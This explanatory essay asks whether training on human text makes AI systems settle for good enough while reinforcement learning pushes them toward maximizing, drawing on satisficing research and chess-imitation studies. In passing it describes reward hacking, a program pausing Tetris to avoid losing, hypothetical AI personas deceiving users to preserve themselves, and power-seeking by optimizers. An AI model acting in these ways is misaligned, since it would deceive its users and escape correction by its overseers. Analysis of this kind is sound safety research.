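# Imitating human text versus maximizing reward as sources of moderate behavior in AI

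## Two training objectives and the argument for moderation

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. They first train a network to predict text, most of it written by people. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn higher scores. Many older worries in AI safety concern machines that pursue a goal to the extreme, by whatever means work best. People rarely act that way, so one argument for optimism is that a network trained to reproduce human text will pick up the human habit of stopping at good enough, and that any pull toward extremes must come from reinforcement learning. Critics have disputed every step of this argument, and some people who accept much of it doubt that it will matter for far more capable systems.

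### From prediction to reward

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy switches the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the network computes that many probabilities at each step. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

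Training begins with random parameters. In next-token prediction, developers run the network over a large collection of documents and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection for Llama 3 ran to more than 15 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had later training, gives the name and the dates of both terms, then stops.

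All training after next-token prediction is called post-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the network to predict the answers. The loss function is the same as before, so this is still imitation, though not necessarily of humans. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on roughly 10,000 examples written mostly by people, while Tülu 3 was fine-tuned on about a million that came mostly from other models.

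Reinforcement learning comes next. In the version based on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer version replaces the reward model with a check that the answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training. Lambert describes Tülu 3's run as small, on about 10,000 prompts, while the developers of DeepSeek R1 continued theirs until the model stopped improving. In some 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists.

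### What each objective rewards

Take a single situation. Let p(a) be the share of the data in which action a occurs, and π(a) the probability the policy gives it. Next-token prediction minimizes the cross-entropy:

H(p, π) = −Σ p(a) log π(a)

This is the average surprise of the network at what people actually wrote. It is closely related to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

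KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / π(a)] = H(p, π) − H(p)

The last term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the network, so lowering the cross-entropy is the same as lowering the divergence from the data. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) sets this out for whole documents. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal solution is π = p. The loss over a whole corpus is the sum of the cross-entropies for each context, weighted by how often the context occurs, so errors in rare contexts add little to the loss.

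Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a)

In tasks with many steps, the reward is a sum over time. When a chatbot gives a single reply, the whole reply usually counts as one action, so the short formula is enough. Moving probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one always raises J. The ideal solution puts probability 1 on the highest-scoring action, unless several actions tie.

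An example by the economist Joshua Gans makes the contrast concrete. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers three possible outputs with a true quality, which nobody observes directly, and a reward that blends true quality with a spurious score. Suppose that his starting distribution is what people wrote:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
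| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward in training | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Ideal policy for prediction | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Ideal policy for reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor's cross-entropy is about 0.78 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy that put 98% on C and 1% on each of the others would score about 4.5, which is far worse. But a policy that always outputs C has a higher expected reward than the predictor, 0.64 compared with 0.55. The formula for J doesn't include how often people choose C, so the fact that they choose it only 2% of the time makes no difference once its reward is highest.

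Aboulalaâ points out that if a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, a faithful model should write it 45% of the time. Always writing it would over-represent it, so prediction does not require picking the most common action.

### Why the order in the KL divergence matters

KL(p ‖ π) and KL(π ‖ p) differ in how they penalize a policy for leaving out actions that people take. In KL(p ‖ π), the order that prediction uses, the term for any action that occurs in the data grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero, so the network must keep some probability on everything people did, including C. KL(π ‖ p) weights each term by the policy's own probability, so an action that the policy never takes adds nothing, however common it is among people. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, gives this as the formal reason why the first order covers every behavior while the second allows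 collapse onto one. In the three-output example, a policy that always writes A has an infinite KL(p ‖ π) but a KL(π ‖ p) of only 0.71 nats.

The same thing happens when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, a case that *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through. Minimizing KL(data ‖ model) centers the curve at the overall mean and widens it until it spans both peaks. Minimizing KL(model ‖ data) settles it on one peak. (Most writers call the first order forward and the second reverse, but Zeng and colleagues attach "forward" to the second, so the arguments are a safer guide than the name.)

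The wide curve covers both peaks, but it also covers the gap between them, where there may be hardly any data. A language model likewise assigns a little probability to thousands of implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if these probabilities add up to 3% at each step, a 500-token passage is almost certain to contain at least one such token, and all the later text then builds on it. Deployed systems usually exclude these tokens before sampling.

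A small divergence does give some assurance about individual actions. If KL(p ‖ π) is below δ nats, no action's probability can be off by more than √(δ/2), a bound that *TMPO* takes from a standard inequality. When δ is 0.02, the bound is 0.1, which is informative for A and B. It is very loose for C, whose true share is 0.02, and rare actions like C matter most for safety.

### Maximizers, satisficers and proxy rewards

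A maximizer picks the action that scores highest on its objective. A satisficer, a term introduced by Herbert Simon, accepts the first option that meets a threshold and stops searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night but doesn't need to collect as much as possible.

An agent's reason for stopping may matter as much as the fact that it stops. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) traces satisficing to limits on information, computation and time. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* treats it as aiming for a range of acceptable outcomes, not just as a way to approximate optimizing with less effort. A machine that had copied people's reasons for stopping, but could search far faster than they can, might go on much longer than they do if the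 first account is right, but would stop where they do if the second is.

A satisficer will take an extreme option if that is the first one to meet its threshold. For this argument, moderate behavior means pursuing a goal with ordinary human effort and methods and avoiding extreme strategies. Imitation is supposed to produce this by drawing actions from the range that people use. Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution, are based on the same idea.

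The case against strong maximization starts from the fact that the training reward is a proxy, a measurable score that only approximates what the designers want. This is an instance of the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality early in training. Harder optimization then moves the policy toward outputs that were scarce in the data behind the reward, where the score no longer tracks quality.

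Output C is a small example of Goodhart's law. Reward and true quality are positively correlated across the starting distribution, so the reward looks sound when tested on typical outputs. Yet maximizing it lowers average quality from 0.743 to 0.4. Experiments with language models show the same pattern. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance under a stronger one. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. Output C is closest to the extremal form, in which a relationship that holds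 over the usual range fails at the extremes.

A bad answer is a mild failure compared with what people fear from agents that act in the world. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalls a game-playing program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In a later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that a powerful optimizer would take "it's good if the human is happy" just as literally, so forcibly drugging the human would count as a solution. People who worry about maximizers expect them to seek self-preservation and power because both are useful for many goals.

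However, training a policy to maximize reward does not necessarily produce an agent that aims at reward. The formula for J describes what training selects for, and a network could score well without aiming at reward. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* makes this point about models that cheat on their tasks, arguing that their motives remain ambiguous even when their written reasoning mentions reward. Likewise, predictors need not aim at accuracy.

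### The argument in five premises

Versions of the argument for moderation go back some years. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already contains the thought that an agent imitating aligned human behavior well enough should be aligned as well. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that since no human has ever gained total control over humanity, a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. Even Byrnes, who expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless by default, grants in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that systems trained by imitation are an exception, because the people they imitate are not ruthless. Applied to effort and means, the reasoning runs as follows:

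1. **People mostly satisfice.** In most of what they do, they look for an acceptable result by ordinary means and then stop.
2. **Text records this.** The documents in the training data show people settling for good enough about as often as they really do.
3. **Training matches the text.** Minimizing cross-entropy brings the network's probabilities close to the frequencies in the data.
4. **Sampled behavior inherits it.** When the network acts by drawing from those probabilities, extreme strategies are as rare as they are among people.
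5. **Later training preserves it.** Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the pattern largely in place.

Critics object least to the claim that people satisfice, or settle for options that are good enough, but what keeps human behavior moderate is open to doubt. Byrnes attributes humanity's inventions, from language to industry, to goal-directed search in human brains, and he thinks social instincts keep that search from turning ruthless. If he is right, a network needs to copy those instincts more than the human threshold for what is good enough.

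The premise about text is more open to objection. Much of the training data is fiction or raw data dumps, as *Foom & Doom 2* notes, and neither is a sample of how people act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that we should expect a network trained on human writing to also learn malicious behavior and the pursuit of power. Coverage makes this worse, since the training objective preserves even the rare 2%. The data now also includes AI-generated text, which further weakens its link to people.

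The most discussed objections to the claim that training makes the model match the text concern learned search, which is computation inside the network that compares possible futures before choosing an output. Cohen and Hutter collect, and reject, six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Most of them describe a subroutine that takes over the imitator's behavior to pursue its own goals. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that good prediction requires choosing where to direct attention, that these choices must serve accuracy, and that control over humanity would serve accuracy best. A less dramatic worry is that the imitator will make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* supports the approach but makes safety conditional on the model continuing to act as the person would in new circumstances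 and over long runs.

The main objection to inferring moderate behavior from learned probabilities is that a network can simulate immoderate characters. It learns how often text appears in a given context, and the context can suggest an unusual writer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a prompt evokes a particular persona, and that some personas, placed in the AI's position, would deceive users to preserve themselves. If so, the fact that most people are moderate gives little assurance that the AI will be.

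Opinion divides most sharply over the premise about later training. Researchers at Anthropic hold that next-token prediction teaches a network many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a moderate, human-like character could survive the reward stage. *Foom & Doom 2* supports this view with admittedly made-up numbers. A correct answer to a hard proof might have probability 10⁻⁵⁰ in a random network, 0.1% after next-token prediction, 1% after training on feedback and 30% after training on verifiable rewards. Next-token prediction would then account for 47 of the roughly 49 orders of magnitude of improvement. But Byrnes warns in the same essay that this pattern may not hold as reinforcement learning scales up, which is already happening.

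Others think reinforcement learning already does more than choose among human characters. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* points to written reasoning that becomes harder for people to read under strong reward pressure. Choosing among human characters would not produce this. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the penalty is enough. Cohen and Hutter's confidence in imitators does not extend to imitators trained further with reinforcement learning.

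A further objection applies even if all five premises are true. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that even a perfect imitator can outperform its source only in speed and consistency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sets a slightly higher limit, arguing that a system that predicts people could produce what some future person would write, but nothing beyond what a conceivable human could. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that either language models will keep drawing their abilities from imitation and never get far beyond the human record, or someone will take them further by adding outcome-driven search, and the ruthlessness will return. The argument for moderation could then be sound but apply only to systems that developers will replace with more capable ones.

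## Whether human-written text records people settling for good enough

Economists and psychologists have shown that people often stop looking before they find the best option. A network trained on human text can learn that habit only if it shows in what people write, and people are selective about what they write down. Even where the habit shows, it may come from human limits that a more capable system would not share.

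### Simon's account of satisficing

Economists of the 1950s usually modeled a decision-maker who knows every option, can put a value on every outcome and picks the best. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. In his simplest alternative, a person rates each outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller takes the first one above that price.

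In the middle of a chess game, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a clearly winning line, Simon cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

The threshold, or aspiration level, rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when such options are scarce. Simon worked out that a fully informed seller should set each day's minimum price at what the seller can expect to get by waiting. But that takes almost complete knowledge of future offers, so he expected real sellers to start high, watch the offers and adjust. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe a study of the online used-car market in which virtually all dealers did something similar, starting with a high price and lowering it at fixed intervals until the car sold. The word "satisficing" dates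 from a follow-up paper of 1956, in which Simon showed that an organism with very limited mental abilities could survive on a satisficing rule suited to its surroundings.

### Experiments on when people stop looking

A person's final choice rarely shows whether they compared every option or stopped early. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) describes an experiment designed to find out. New York University students chose from 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as an arithmetic problem with three or seven additions and subtractions. In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit and missed the best option 38% of the time. This error rate rose from 7% with ten simple problems to 65% with forty complicated ones, where the average loss was $7.12.

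Another version tracked how students searched. Each student's payment depended on which option they had selected at a random, secret moment within two minutes, so it made sense to always keep the best option found so far selected. Most of the 76 students moved from lower to higher amounts and stopped once they had selected one above a threshold, which Caplin and colleagues estimated at $6.36 to $15.54, depending on the task. A fixed threshold for each task accounted for about 86% of decisions to stop or continue on simple problems and 78% on complicated ones, compared with 50% for chance. The rule fitted a few students badly.

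In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) found satisficing outside the laboratory when they analyzed about 227 million endgame moves by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players on the chess website Lichess. Computers have solved endgames with up to six pieces, so researchers can look up whether a move wins, draws or loses. Salant and Spenkuch measured how players' choices change in positions with several winning moves when one of those moves is harder to evaluate, for example because checkmate is further off. A satisficer is more likely to pass over the complicated move, so they choose the other winning moves more often. A maximizer compares all the moves under consideration and picks whichever looks best. Because errors in evaluating a complicated move are larger, it sometimes looks better than it is, and the maximizer chooses the other winning moves less often.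 The data fit satisficing, and among players with at least 1,000 recorded choices, Salant and Spenkuch rejected maximization for more than 80%.

The remaining players may have been maximizing, and other studies find that people come close to it. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. The subjects were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and they decided when to stop looking by a rule that combined satisficing with optimal search. Artinger and colleagues report that people approach the optimal stopping rule with practice. In some problems that rule is a form of satisficing. For example, when candidates appear one at a time and rejected ones never return, the strategy most likely to pick the top candidate is to pass over the first 37% and then take the first who beats all of them.

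These studies measure how much effort people put into searching, but moderate behavior also requires pursuing goals by ordinary means. The experiments did not test what people are willing to do to get their way. The students could not get more money than the screen offered, and a chess player who takes the first winning move is still trying to win outright. People can satisfice in how they search while pursuing a single goal as hard as they can. The premise that people mostly satisfice therefore has good support only as a claim about how long they search.

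### What people write down

Let p(a) be the share of occasions on which people take action a, and s(a) the chance that someone writes about it. The action's share of the text is then:

p_text(a) = p(a) s(a) / Σ p(b) s(b)

Suppose people take an extreme action 2% of the time, and writers are 20 times as likely to record an extreme action as an ordinary one. Extreme actions would then make up 29% of the actions in the text, and a network that matched the text perfectly would take them far more often than people do.

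Researchers call this distortion reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes it to people leaving out what everyone already knows and discussing unusual events at length. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats the example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes an earlier comparison of press coverage with actual deaths, which found that newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-represented violent and catastrophic events.

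Text therefore records human ruthlessness more fully than human restraint. Histories and court reports are full of wars, frauds and murders, while hardly anyone writes that they sold a house without deceiving the buyer. But writers usually present ruthless acts as crimes or disasters, so the text includes their judgment of the act. A network also learns what usually follows in each context, so frequent murders in crime reports need not make violence likely in an email about a late delivery. Reporting bias probably does more harm where the selection is harder to notice, as in accounts of how someone built a successful company.

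Editing and publication remove failures and abandoned attempts. Researchers tend to publish the experiments that worked, as *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) notes, and a tutorial gives the method that works but leaves out the time its writer spent on others. Such polished writing makes up much of the training data. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that the output of its system for cleaning web text was 15.9% tutorials, 15.1% professional nonfiction, 14.6% knowledge articles such as encyclopedia entries, and 11.5% personal blogs. The mix varies between collections. In a sample of FineWeb, another web collection, *DoTA-RAG* (2025) found 17.4% news articles, 15.6% personal blogs and 14.9% product pages.

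Developers' quality filters change the mix of text again. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats to see which kinds of page these filters favor. The selections of FineWeb-Edu, which filters for educational value, resembled a mixture tuned for a test of academic knowledge. That mixture gave extra weight to science, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Another filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, so it may select human writing for its similarity to a model's output.

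However, people don't always optimize the work they finish. Someone who writes a recipe or a forum answer typically gives one method that works, without claiming it is the best, so a network that copies the text is copying a satisfactory solution.

Fiction may favor driven characters, since someone who accepts the first tolerable option rarely makes a good story. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, for conflict and other features of narrative. They did not score how hard characters pursue their goals, and they counted inner struggle and resistance to institutions as conflict, so their conflict scores do not measure ruthlessness. Reddit posts and books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, scored high on conflict and on showing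 events through a character's eyes. Writing about crime and law scored high on conflict but low on perspective. Most web text, however, contained little drama. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores for conflict, emotion and characters' reasoning clustered near 1, even though the sample deliberately over-represented narrative.

Code, proofs, game records and market data often contain the results of long optimization. Programmers may have spent years speeding up a widely used library, and a textbook proof may be the neatest of many that mathematicians tried. Such material can be a modest share of the training data at first and a larger share later. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a text model that learns to spot replaced words instead of predicting the next one. Two code collections made up 4.5% of its data in the first stage of training and 10.3% in the second, while one collection of mathematical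 web pages rose from 0.4% to 5.6%.

Data can also look optimized when nobody was maximizing. In the used-car study that Artinger and colleagues describe, a model of equilibrium pricing fitted both the average price and the spread of prices, but the dealers were following a simple rule of starting high and cutting the price at intervals. A single day's price list would show only the equilibrium, because the rule is visible only in each car's price history.

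Like the price list, most text records outcomes and omits the point at which someone stopped looking. Caplin and colleagues had to record provisional choices because satisficing cannot be identified from final choices alone without extra assumptions, such as a fixed order of search. Johnson and colleagues did not look for choices in their Dolma study, but only about 35% of the three-sentence passages they drew to train their classifier described two or more events that had actually happened. The rest had no sequence of events, so they could hardly show someone searching and then stopping.

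This omission may not matter much for a model that only has to reproduce results. Salant and Spenkuch detected satisficing from final moves alone because they had so many of them. A network that matched the students' final choices would miss the best option as often as the students did, even if its training data never showed anyone deciding to stop. But an agent that does its own searching, for example by running experiments for days, must decide when to stop, and it has fewer examples to copy. People are most likely to explain on forums and personal blogs that they stopped because something was good enough. Johnson and colleagues point out that a training mixture heavy on Reddit would amplify characters' inner lives, while one heavy on Wikipedia would diminish them, so developers' choice of sources affects how many of these explanations the training data includes.

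### Limited ability or values

Even if text conveys human moderation accurately, a more capable imitator may not keep it. People may stop looking for something better because further search is too slow or difficult for them, because they don't want the most they could get, or because they object to the means of getting it.

Simon mainly emphasized ability, arguing that his models are useful precisely because people's knowledge and capabilities are limited. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. The students accepted less when checking was harder. With ten options, their threshold was $9.54 for simple problems and $6.36 for complicated ones, and with forty, it was $15.54 and $10.84. The chess results are similar. According to NBER's *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* (2022), a summary of an earlier version of the study, masters and grandmasters make fewer mistakes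 than other players when all the winning moves are complex enough, and more time to think also improves play.

A model of optimal search from Caplin and colleagues shows what happens as looking gets cheaper. Let κ be the cost of spending one period examining an option, q the chance that this reveals its value, and F the distribution of values. The searcher should stop at the threshold u that solves:

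∫ (z − u) dF(z) = κ/q, taken over all values z above u

The left side is the expected gain from seeing one more option, and the right side is the expected cost. In the experiment, the amounts followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4 and a cap of $35. The threshold is about $8 if seeing one more option costs 50 cents, about $17 if it costs 5 cents, and about $25 if it costs half a cent. As the cost approaches zero, the threshold approaches the maximum, so the satisficer becomes a maximizer.

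The students did not follow this formula exactly. They set higher thresholds when there were more options, which the formula does not predict, and showed no sign of lowering them over time in the version of the experiment where it predicts they would. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb. An imitator might apply such a rule unchanged in new situations, which would help keep it moderate. But under Simon's rule, the threshold rises as satisfactory options become easier to find, so an imitator that got better at searching would still become more demanding.

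Simon also sketches an explanation based on what people want. A seller may gain so little from money beyond some point that "satisfactory" fairly describes the preference itself. People also judge many choices on several scales with no common measure, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, and may accept an option only if it is good enough on each. Someone who chooses this way will not sacrifice everything else to raise one score, however well they can search. Simon also gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not calculate. They disliked that option and tried to invent safer ones. Honesty and concern for others could be further scales, each with a minimum that people would not go below for any profit. The social instincts that Byrnes credits with keeping people from ruthlessness would have a similar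 effect.

An exact copy of human behavior would keep both kinds of restraint, since it would copy people's mistakes too. But developers want models that do better than people, so they give them more time and more attempts, which makes it easier to search for better options. Human text includes chess games by beginners and by grandmasters, and the stronger players' moves are closer to the best. A network that has learned this trend should predict that a player stronger than any human would make fewer mistakes and settle less often. Values are different, because someone who refuses to cheat customers has no reason to start when their arithmetic improves. But some apparent values depend on limited ability. If people are honest only because they expect to get caught, a more capable imitator of them might not be held back in the same way.

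On a hopeful reading, a network trained on human text learns what people refuse to do as well as how long they search before settling. Most of that text is mundane, and people constantly write about norms in laws, complaints, apologies and reviews. A skeptic can reply that the best-measured part of human moderation depends on ability, and that everyday restraint is often left out of text because of reporting bias. The hopeful reading is stronger for systems with roughly human speed and skill, because limited ability and values then both favor stopping. It weakens as searching takes less effort, and none of these experiments shows how much moderation would remain if only values supported it.

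## How closely a trained predictor matches human behavior

Even if text records people settling for good enough, a network will do the same only if training brings its probabilities close to human frequencies and its outputs follow those probabilities. Chess is a good place to test both conditions because complete records exist for millions of human games and engines can evaluate the quality of each move. For language models, most of the evidence comes from economic games and psychology experiments, and how closely a model matches people depends on whether it has had post-training.

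### Sampling temperature

Software that runs a language model does not have to draw tokens exactly as often as the network's probabilities suggest. It usually applies a setting called temperature, T, which reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the predictor's probabilities unchanged. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares each number and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1. Always choosing that action is called greedy decoding. Temperatures between 0 and 1 are common, so many systems already fall between matching people and always choosing the most popular action.

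A low temperature can make behavior more moderate by making rare actions rarer. In Gans's example, people choose output C 2% of the time, and its probability falls to about 0.08% at a temperature of 0.5 (and rises to 5.6% at 1.5). But if the context makes an extreme action the most likely one, as in a thriller, a low temperature makes that action close to certain.

Temperature also applies to one token at a time, while an action usually takes many tokens. Suppose 60% of people would choose plan A and begin their description of it with one of three equally common words. The other 40% would choose plan B and always begin with a fourth word. Greedy decoding picks plan B, because its opening word has a probability of 40% and the others have 20% each.

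### Chess networks that predict human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1525 at the time, and 10% of players were above 2000. The training resembles next-token prediction, with a move in place of a token and no reward for winning.

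Each network's peak accuracy was between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves, and each did best on players near the level it had learned from. Two engines that play to win did worse. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves, and Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, matched at most 41%. Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead made it weaker but did not make it play more like a human. Even the weakened versions matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. At least in chess, then, a maximizer with less time to search is a poor substitute for a person who stops searching early.

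Maia also reproduces human mistakes. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, according to Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*.

Later networks have improved slightly on these results. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3 on a test set where the original Maia networks scored 51.6%. GPT-3.5, a general language model that had some post-training and was not meant to play chess, scored 53.7%.

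No predictor could get close to 100% accuracy, because players in the same position choose different moves, so a predictor with 57% accuracy can still be a good imitator. If 60% of players choose one move, 30% another and 10% a third, a network that knows these shares perfectly and always names the likeliest move is right only 60% of the time. If it samples from the shares instead, it agrees with a randomly chosen player just 46% of the time, even though it behaves exactly like the population. Move-matching accuracy therefore favors always picking the likeliest move (greedy decoding) and is a poor measure of whether the rarer moves have the right probabilities. Part of the remaining error comes from personal style. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning a Maia network on one player's games raises accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this requires at least 5,000 games.

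Having an imitator play against people is a better test of how closely it matches them. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games and had several versions of it play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They set each version to its opponent's rating, except the greedy one, which always aimed at a 2500 level. The table shows how strongly each version played.

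| System | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 | Average gap from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, likeliest move | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, sampling at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, greedy | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, sampling with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Sampling at temperature 1 comes close to matching weak players but falls about 350 points short of experts, because the network makes blunders that strong players avoid. Adding search, in which the software tries out possible continuations before choosing a move, closed the gap. Search also slightly improved predictions of moves by players rated above 2300, whereas McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Experts calculate ahead, so a program that imitates them apparently needs to do some calculation too.

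Allie also learned how much effort people make. Its predictions of how long a player would think had a correlation of about 0.70 with the real times, though they tended to be too short. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where the player had played on. This is unusually direct evidence that a predictor can learn when people stop. But in the adaptive version, the amount of search is the predicted thinking time multiplied by a constant that the developers choose, so imitation determines how search varies between positions but doesn't limit the total.

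### Playing better than the people imitated

A network that always plays the move it predicts as most likely can play better than anyone in its training data. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports a Lichess blitz rating of 1487 for the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100. Anderson and colleagues compare it to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes average out. If 60% of players find the right move in a position and the rest scatter over several wrong ones, each player has a 40% chance of going wrong, but the network always plays the right move. Averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes, so if 60% of players choose the same wrong move, the network always plays it.

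In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this effect systematically.

"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" describes three networks trained on Lichess games, each using only players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and measures their strength in games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays the move it gives the highest probability, the first two both reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not exceed its ceiling.

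They also proved that plain sampling cannot do this. Suppose that k experts each label an equal, random share of the data. The ideal predictor π is then the average of the experts' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

J(π) = (1/k) Σ J(fᵢ) ≤ max J(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator at temperature 1 performs at an average of the experts it imitates, so it never outperforms the best one. At a low temperature it can, but only if the most popular action is better, on average, than what the best expert does. This requires the experts to make different errors. The network trained on players rated below 1500 probably failed to outperform them because their choices varied less, and the measured variety of moves in common positions did fall as the rating ceiling rose.

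Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network with a ceiling of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Language models answering questions about Wikipedia articles also did better at low temperatures.

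This matters for satisficing because stopping early often looks like an error in the data. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator of the students in Caplin and colleagues' study would miss the best amount of money as often as the students did. With greedy decoding, it would miss the best amount only in problems where the students chose a particular wrong amount more often than the best one, which is probably uncommon when mistakes are spread over many options. Its final choices could then look like a maximizer's even though all the students were satisficing.

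Still, this kind of improvement is mild. When each action is a single token, greedy decoding always picks something that many people do, so it adds skill without adding unusual methods. (Keeping the highest-scoring of many samples, by contrast, can favor a rare action.) Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

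### Small errors that compound

An imitator learns from situations that people got themselves into. Once it acts on its own, a small mistake can put it in a situation that its data hardly covers, where it is more likely to make another. A self-driving car trained only on good driving may drift toward the edge of the road and fail to steer back.

Ross and Bagnell derived the classic bound on this problem in 2010. Suppose that the imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, that a task lasts H steps, and that after its first error it may get every remaining step wrong. An error at the first step can spoil H steps, an error at the second can spoil H − 1, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most:

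ε [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

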